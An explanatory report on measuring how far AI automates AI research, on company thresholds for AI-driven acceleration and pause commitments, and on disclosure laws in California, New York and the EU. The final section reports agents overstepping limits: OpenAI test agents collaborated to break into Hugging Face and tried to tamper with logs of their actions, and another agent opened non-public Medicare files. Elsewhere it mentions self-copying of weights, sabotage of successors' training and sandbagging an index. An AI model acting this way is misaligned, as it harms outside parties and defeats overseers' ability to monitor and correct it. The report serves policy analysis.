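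Outside groups could also write the time-tracking software and design the surveys, which would make answers from different companies easier to compare. Confidential reporting makes sense for the more revealing figures. Rivals could learn a lot about a company's plans from a breakdown of its computing power, for example. Governments could publish totals for the industry, but these might not show that one company was far ahead of the rest.

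Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Of the computing power used for research done by AI, about 12% went to safety. These figures cover only how the company allocated its computing power, not the results, so they don't show that AI was speeding up safety research twice as much as other research. Anthropic notes that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

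Two weaknesses affect nearly the whole list. Most of the measurements record automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may appear when there is little time left to respond. The companies themselves would also collect most of the data, and they might understate automation to avoid government intervention or overstate it to attract investors.

### The share of code that AI writes

The figure companies quote most often is the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite Google's figure of 50% of new code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, so both numbers could be right.

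Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically, so people wrote less than 20%. The larger weakness is that every line counts equally, though ten lines that change how a model learns may matter more than a thousand lines of routine tests.

The share also doesn't show whether AI replaced human work or added to it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of the 800, 160 lines come from other sources, but if it writes 90%, only 80 do. A difference of ten percentage points, no larger than the one between Anthropic's two estimates, could change whether people seem to be writing more code than before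 or less. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that covers research as well as programming. It uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and did not reach AL5 in any of the work measured.

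"Leads" is slightly misleading here, because a person still decides that the task is worth doing and supervises it. At AL5, the system would find the problem itself and deploy its own solution. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly automation advanced. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it. Somebody also has to choose how to weight each kind of task, and the percentage can change a lot depending on whether the weights reflect hours, money or importance.

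Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Decisions that people make in conversation may never enter those records, which could make the human contribution look smaller than it was. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate the contribution of a similar model, and changing the rating model between readings could account for some of the apparent trend. Anthropic could check for these problems by re-rating the February records with the newer model and by asking people to rate a sample without seeing the model's answers.

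Anthropic ran a check of this kind on a separate test of research judgment. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. The judge, a Claude model that could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore did not always favour the models, and the two results show how much a published percentage can depend on which cases a company selects.

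### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI's own data show that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few days' work in the definition. The figure does not distinguish between a brief clarification and help without which the agent would have failed. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded the cases where the outcome was uncertain. The company did find that success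 rates generally rose between January and July.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time is also an odd measure of work, because an agent that fails for eight hours adds a full day to the total, while an agent that becomes twice as fast adds half as much for the same job.

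Some of OpenAI's less prominent statistics may be more informative. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was still a very small share of it, although every category had grown since January. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, which suggests that they were asking agents instead. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. It calls its methods preliminary and says that indicators such as the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

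### Why self-reports are weak evidence

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported came from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees. The poll covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excludes extra work of little value. Respondents still had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

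People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes a 2025 trial in which METR studied 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects they had worked on for years. The programmers listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, and afterwards they still believed that it had reduced it by 20%.

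The trial was small, and its margin of error ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. It also tested early 2025 tools on programmers who knew their projects extremely well, so it is weak evidence of how much today's agents help. It is better evidence that surveys are unreliable, because the programmers' beliefs about the tools' effect didn't match the measured effect.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported results in February, though by then it no longer trusted the trial's design. AI now seemed to save the ten returning programmers about 18% of their time, with a margin of error from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. The estimated saving for the newcomers was 4%, and the margin of error again included no effect.

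The main reason was that programmers had come to like AI too much to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One held back tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take twenty hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to two hours each without affecting the others. AI would reduce the total from 200 hours to 146, a saving of 27%, but if the programmer withheld those three tasks, the trial would show no saving.

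The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its own estimates were probably too low. It called the new data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". The increase seems well supported, because the biases METR identified mostly hid gains from AI, but its size remains unknown. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and experiments in which everyone is assigned the same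 tasks.

METR has criticized the staff surveys that AI companies rely on. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after assessing the company from the inside that autumn, also gave little weight to the informal polls behind the twelvefold figure, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as faster progress for the whole company.

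### How a high share can go with modest gains

Even an accurate measure of automation would not show how much faster research had become. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project is finished in 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

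The gain is much smaller if the 80% refers to code. If programming takes up 30 of the 100 days and AI does 80% of it ten times faster, the project takes about 78 days, which is about 1.3 times faster. Automation can also add to the work that remains. In the first example, if checking the AI's output stretches the other 20 days to 30, the project takes 38 days and the speedup drops from 3.6 times to 2.6 times.

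Studies of ordinary software companies have also found that AI agents increase the amount of code written more than the amount of work completed. Kim's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on research by MIT and the Wharton School covering more than 100,000 programmers. Agents that worked alongside the programmers increased the lines of code they produced by 741% and the changes they submitted by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. A Harvard study of more than 700 companies, described in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, found 30% more code but no significant change in how quickly companies completed planned work. Changes took 49% longer to be accepted after submission, and the share that reviewers sent back nearly doubled.

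In AI research, unlike ordinary software development, an experiment can be useful without becoming a product. But the research also has steps that faster coding does not shorten, such as waiting for a training run or for people to review the code.

The same arithmetic means that when little human work remains, a small rise in an automation index can accompany a large gain in speed. If the automated part takes almost no time, automating 90% of the work makes the whole ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster, though the index rises by only nine points. Chan and colleagues warn that progress could accelerate sharply once AI takes over the last task people do, such as setting the direction of research. A shortage of computing power could prevent the full hundredfold gain, but a regulator watching for a large change in the index could still miss a large acceleration.

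### What no developer reports systematically

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found in October that several developers say AI generates most of their new code. But no developer systematically reports how much of its research AI automates, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from AI-generated ideas.

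Anthropic's index is a start on the first of these, and the company plans to publish its measurements regularly. Nobody can yet compare it with OpenAI's count of agent-workdays. A common measure may come soon, because OpenAI already sorts its agents' work using a list of research activities, also from Epoch AI. If both companies rated each activity on that list from AL0 to AL5, outsiders could see which parts of the research each company had automated.

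It is harder to report where improvements come from, because ideas rarely have a single source. A researcher might ask an agent for ten suggestions, choose one and change it considerably before it works. Still, whenever a company adds an improvement to its main training process, it could record whether people or AI proposed and tested it, and how much it helped. Those records would come closer than the share of code written by AI to showing whether AI's contributions reach the next model, which determines whether the process is self-reinforcing.

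## Company thresholds for AI-driven acceleration

Measuring automation doesn't commit a company to act on the results, so AI companies use capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. A working threshold has a definition of the ability, a test for it, a person who decides whether a model has reached it, and a promised consequence. For example, a company might promise to move a model's weights to isolated machines once its head of security decides that the model can complete 40 out of 50 set research tasks.

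If a threshold's test leaves much to judgment, the person who decides can always find that a model falls just short. Even an honest decision changes little if the consequence of crossing the threshold is weak. The companies also write their own thresholds, apply them to their own models and can rewrite them at any time.

### The triggers and what follows

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for "Automated R&D in key domains". In principle this covers energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably due to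 automation.

To find dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains much of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

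Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. But the words "expect" and "plausible" make the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic can act on a forecast and doesn't have to prove that AI was the cause.

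Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

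For models at this level, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for anything suspicious. It also plans to test its models for bad behaviour and publish the findings, with at least one outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under these, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its models have no dangerous goals, and that neither a leading state nor a malicious employee, even the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Since AI may have produced much of the evidence, the developer should also consider whether AI manipulated it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

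The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level, at which OpenAI requires stronger security, if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had defined adequate safeguards.

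The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and a higher one for a model that could replace any Google team working on AI, at a similar cost. Both levels call for tighter security around the model's weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise these documents, so the current wording may differ. If the wording has not changed much, a company whose progress tripled in speed because of AI would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold speed at which OpenAI promised to stop.

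Autonomous replication has largely dropped out of these lists, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic downgraded its replication threshold in October 2024 because it decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify the next tier of safeguards. The closest substitute in version 3.4 of its policy covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage, such as by interfering with the training of their successors. Google DeepMind's first framework in 2024 included a level for models that could rent computers and run copies of themselves, but its 2025 versions omitted it.

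### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had a much firmer consequence. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed the company to release or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

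In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research.

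The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company slows that company much more than it slows the field. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. If a company keeps such a promise only until rivals get close, those rivals have no reason to think it will ever stop.

Anthropic retains two commitments to delay development. The first applies if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automation threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which even one rival is careless,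 the situation most likely to tempt a company to neglect precautions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, which helps managers who already want to pause but doesn't require anyone to.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Version 3.0 replaced the old trigger with regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. If the company keeps its freedom to decide, the quality of these explanations matters a great deal. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the earlier version of its research threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

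The first Risk Report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May 2026, METR published a review that found the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because of its staff survey. The survey's answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A project can run several times faster while people still do a fifth of the work, so evidence that a model can't replace researchers doesn't show that it can't speed them up dangerously.

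METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a publicly available model that many users had three months to try, but it would be almost no help in judging a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

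METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and indicators that would give earlier warning. It also published an updated review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The review therefore seems to have improved the argument, though it came three months after Anthropic released the model.

### Redefining the threshold

Anthropic had to revise its definition of acceleration repeatedly during 2026. In version 3.0, the standard was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

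Under the July revision, AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic excluded such cases because the opposing forces might continue to cancel out. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

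Anthropic's speedup estimates meanwhile rose quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's next Risk Report, published in August, that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. In September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times and that a later card for a smaller model, Haiku, gave about 1.7.

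In early November, Anthropic amended its IPO filing to tell investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was more informative than a generic risk warning because it named a particular threshold and suggested that it was close. The word "may" is weak evidence by itself, since companies warn investors about many risks to avoid being sued for omitting one.

### Cotra's case that Anthropic had already crossed it

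On 6 November Cotra argued that Anthropic had already reached the policy's threshold. The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and had attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra reasoned that both of the policy's conditions seemed to be met, since the pace had roughly doubled and automation was at least plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

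Her argument is strong on attribution, since METR went further than "plausible". The doubling is less certain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could easily be above or below two.

METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's definition. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the definition requires the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. If coding agents were already helping in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the real acceleration is greater than 1.9. If progress was unusually fast over an earlier span of three model generations, the acceleration is smaller.

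METR's finding also concerned well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to AI capabilities as a whole. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, which is much messier. He reports that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than projected from METR's benchmarks. This is a good reason to distrust a single index, but Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the only company this threshold applies to.

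Others question what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that Anthropic had not increased its computing power for training faster than before. Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, replies that companies have also hugely increased the computing power they use to run finished models, which write code, design experiments and produce training data. But this is only partly a rival explanation, because using more chips to run AI systems that do research is one way a company automates research. Ball's point matters more for whether the acceleration can continue, since chips cost money.

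Anthropic's definition also requires a trend that would probably lead to even greater acceleration, a condition Cotra's summary omits. A company that doubled its pace and stayed there might not meet the definition. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the new pace, so a doubling today does not guarantee a further rise.

Outsiders can't settle most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but only the unreleased models make continuing acceleration hard to deny.

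### Anthropic's determination

On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing again and declared that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic says the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company did not base it on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

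The distinction affects when Anthropic must get an outside review. The policy requires one if Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report covering a model that crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no particular model has, that requirement does not clearly apply. METR's reviews show that Anthropic is willing to do more than the policy requires, but it could stop doing so.

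The commitment to delay covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk. The first is hard to show because OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated researcher, and outsiders know too little about other companies' safeguards to show the second. Anthropic could therefore meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration without being obliged to slow down.

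Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is unclear whether that analysis has appeared. Without it, outsiders know Anthropic's conclusion but not which future models or rate of progress it had in mind.

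Anthropic did slow down in some ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story from 30 November, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the postponement as voluntary and said no safety incident had prompted it. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

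The waiting period limits how fast a self-improving process can grow by lengthening the time between improvements. If a company finished a new model every eight weeks and each model immediately started work on its successor, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a quarter, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would more than double it. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model could keep working during the wait. Anthropic can also shorten the wait at any time, since it chose the measure itself.

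### Precise and vague lines

These difficulties extend beyond Anthropic. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The interviews covered red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

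Thresholds were hard to specify. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A test score is easy to check, but a company can pass or fail the test for reasons that have little to do with runaway improvement. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. Each of Anthropic's revisions brought the wording closer to the danger but left more to judgment.

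Timing was another concern, because a threshold set too early could block useful work and one set too late would not help when people needed it. One researcher at an AI company expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass them without much happening. Another thought that verifying compliance would be extremely difficult, and even harder for red lines between countries. Five of the 25 clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research.

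The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers hold them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, some came through personal contacts, and one author devised the categories alone. The interviewees also spoke a year before anyone reported a doubling at Anthropic, and some may have since changed their minds.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that version 3.0 is too vague to bind anyone, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He wrote that the policy depends on trust because Anthropic decides what counts as a strong argument and can change the text at any time. A former company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues saw the appeal of a cruder rule, describing red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

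The events of November support both sides. Within a few days, Anthropic told investors it might soon meet the threshold and Cotra argued that it already had, and the wording allowed either reading. A fixed number, such as a doubling of growth on one index, would have left less room for dispute, but the estimate was 1.9 with a wide margin of error, so the answer would still have been unclear. A company could also have delayed crossing such a threshold by training its models to do worse on that index.

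How precise a threshold should be depends partly on what it triggers. If crossing it stops a company's research, a false alarm is very disruptive, and managers will want room for judgment. If it triggers only an outside review or a public report, a false alarm takes a few weeks of staff time, and it matters less if the number is a poor proxy for the danger. A company could promise to call in reviewers whenever its models improved 1.5 times as fast as its baseline for six months, and leave harder decisions until the reviewers had reported. By Mowshowitz's account of the Opus 5.5 card, that threshold would have brought in the reviewers by September. Anthropic suggests that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have less demanding consequences.

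## What developers must disclose, to whom and how fast

A law binds a company more firmly than the company's own threshold, which it can rewrite shortly before crossing it. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require the largest AI developers to report on their models. Each law has to settle which companies it covers, what triggers a report, what the report contains, who receives it and how soon. A bad choice on any one of these can make the others less effective. A detailed report due within a day achieves little if nobody at the receiving office can interpret it, and a law that covers only models on sale doesn't require a report on a model the company keeps for itself.

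### Three sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes its main duties as publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year after California's. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a code of practice gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

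| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies, which must also register | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What triggers a report | A new public model, a critical safety incident, or the passing of three months (for risks from internal use) | Much the same | A model reaching the computing threshold or the market, a serious incident, or a material change in risk |
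| What it contains | Safety framework and test results; short incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Much the same | Detailed reports on each model; causes of incidents and the response |
| Who receives it | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
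| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

These deadlines differ more than they appear to, because each law defines an incident differently. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code's examples of a cybersecurity breach include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. In California, a leak of the weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model copied itself out without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious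 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A developer owes California a detailed safety framework once its revenue reaches $500 million (MultiState, 2025). This limit exempts small firms, but it suits self-improving technology poorly, because a company that used its models only to build better ones might have no sales. Such a company would still have to report incidents, since that duty covers every developer of a frontier model, but it would not have to send summaries of the risk from internal use.

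The EU's AI Act refers directly to both self-replication and recursive self-improvement. Its Recital 110 lists risks that general-purpose models could pose, including "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding force of their own and cannot justify departing from the articles, though courts and regulators use them to interpret unclear wording.

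The Commission therefore could not fine a company for breaching Recital 110. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recital is good evidence that these include self-replication and the training of successors. A company that ignored them could breach Article 55. Companies that sign the code have a more definite duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous development of AI among the possible causes.

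Penalties differ even more than deadlines. A provider that breaks the EU's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

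### Where internal use escapes

Once a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but none of this happens while only the company's staff can use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal versions can also be riskier. Companies often give staff "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, and may let internal agents change code or start training runs. By contrast, drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the US regulator before and during testing, long before the drug goes on sale.

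SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define "extensively." A company might decide that a model available to 200 researchers is still being tested, even if those researchers are using it to build the next one.

The law also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The wording does not prevent a company from proposing a six-month schedule. The office does not receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries.

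An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, but lawmakers took them out of the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The public will get some information from the office's annual report to the Legislature on critical safety incidents, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due from 1 January 2027. But that report might not cover an accelerating research programme, because it isn't an incident.

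According to Kwon and Casper's comparison, written before the state finalised the act, New York's version also leaves "extensively" undefined and requires the same quarterly summaries. Registration is an improvement because the state learns which companies should be reporting, though not what models they have. The act also covers only models with a connection to New York, so a company that developed and used a model entirely in California could argue that it didn't have to disclose anything about it to New York.

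In the EU, the problem is when the duties begin. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the Union, and it exempts research systems only if they are built solely for scientific research and development. Providers must submit detailed model reports when they place a model on the EU market. An unreleased model doing research in a Californian data centre may never be placed on that market, and by the time its successor is, the older model will have finished its work.

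A separate EU deadline could give earlier warning. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so the Commission could hear about a model before it exists. The notice would show the model's size but not whether it would be used for AI research. A company that never intended to sell the model in Europe also might not consider itself a provider.

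All these rules also work better for public models, which usually have a version number and a release date, than for internal systems, which staff can retrain or connect to new tools at any time. The EU code requires a company to reassess a model when its risks change materially, but the company decides what is material. California and New York do not specify which changes between reporting dates require a new summary.

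### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Instead they cooperated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that they tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to the technical report it published the following month.

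Most of the delay was in discovering the incident. Reporting deadlines usually run from when the developer finds out, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, a five-day limit on 25 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August, all after the victim, Hugging Face, had told the public. A shorter deadline would have made almost no difference. Faster detection inside OpenAI could have helped, and so could an alert system that sent Hugging Face's disclosure to every developer running such tests that week, with a request to check their logs.

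State deadlines probably would not have applied either, even though the attack was an unusually clear warning of disaster. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose it. Nobody died or was hurt. The attempted tampering comes closer to SB 53's provision on deception, but OpenAI would have had to decide that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a company could honestly decide otherwise.

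The other case involved fewer agents and a much longer delay before disclosure. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 84 days later.

Eighty-four days is nearly a quarter, so even a routine quarterly summary could have arrived about as soon. But California's summaries go to a state emergency office, which has no duty to pass them to the Australian government. Reports required by New York and the EU also go to their own officials. The organisation that most needs to know which files an agent opened may receive none of these reports.

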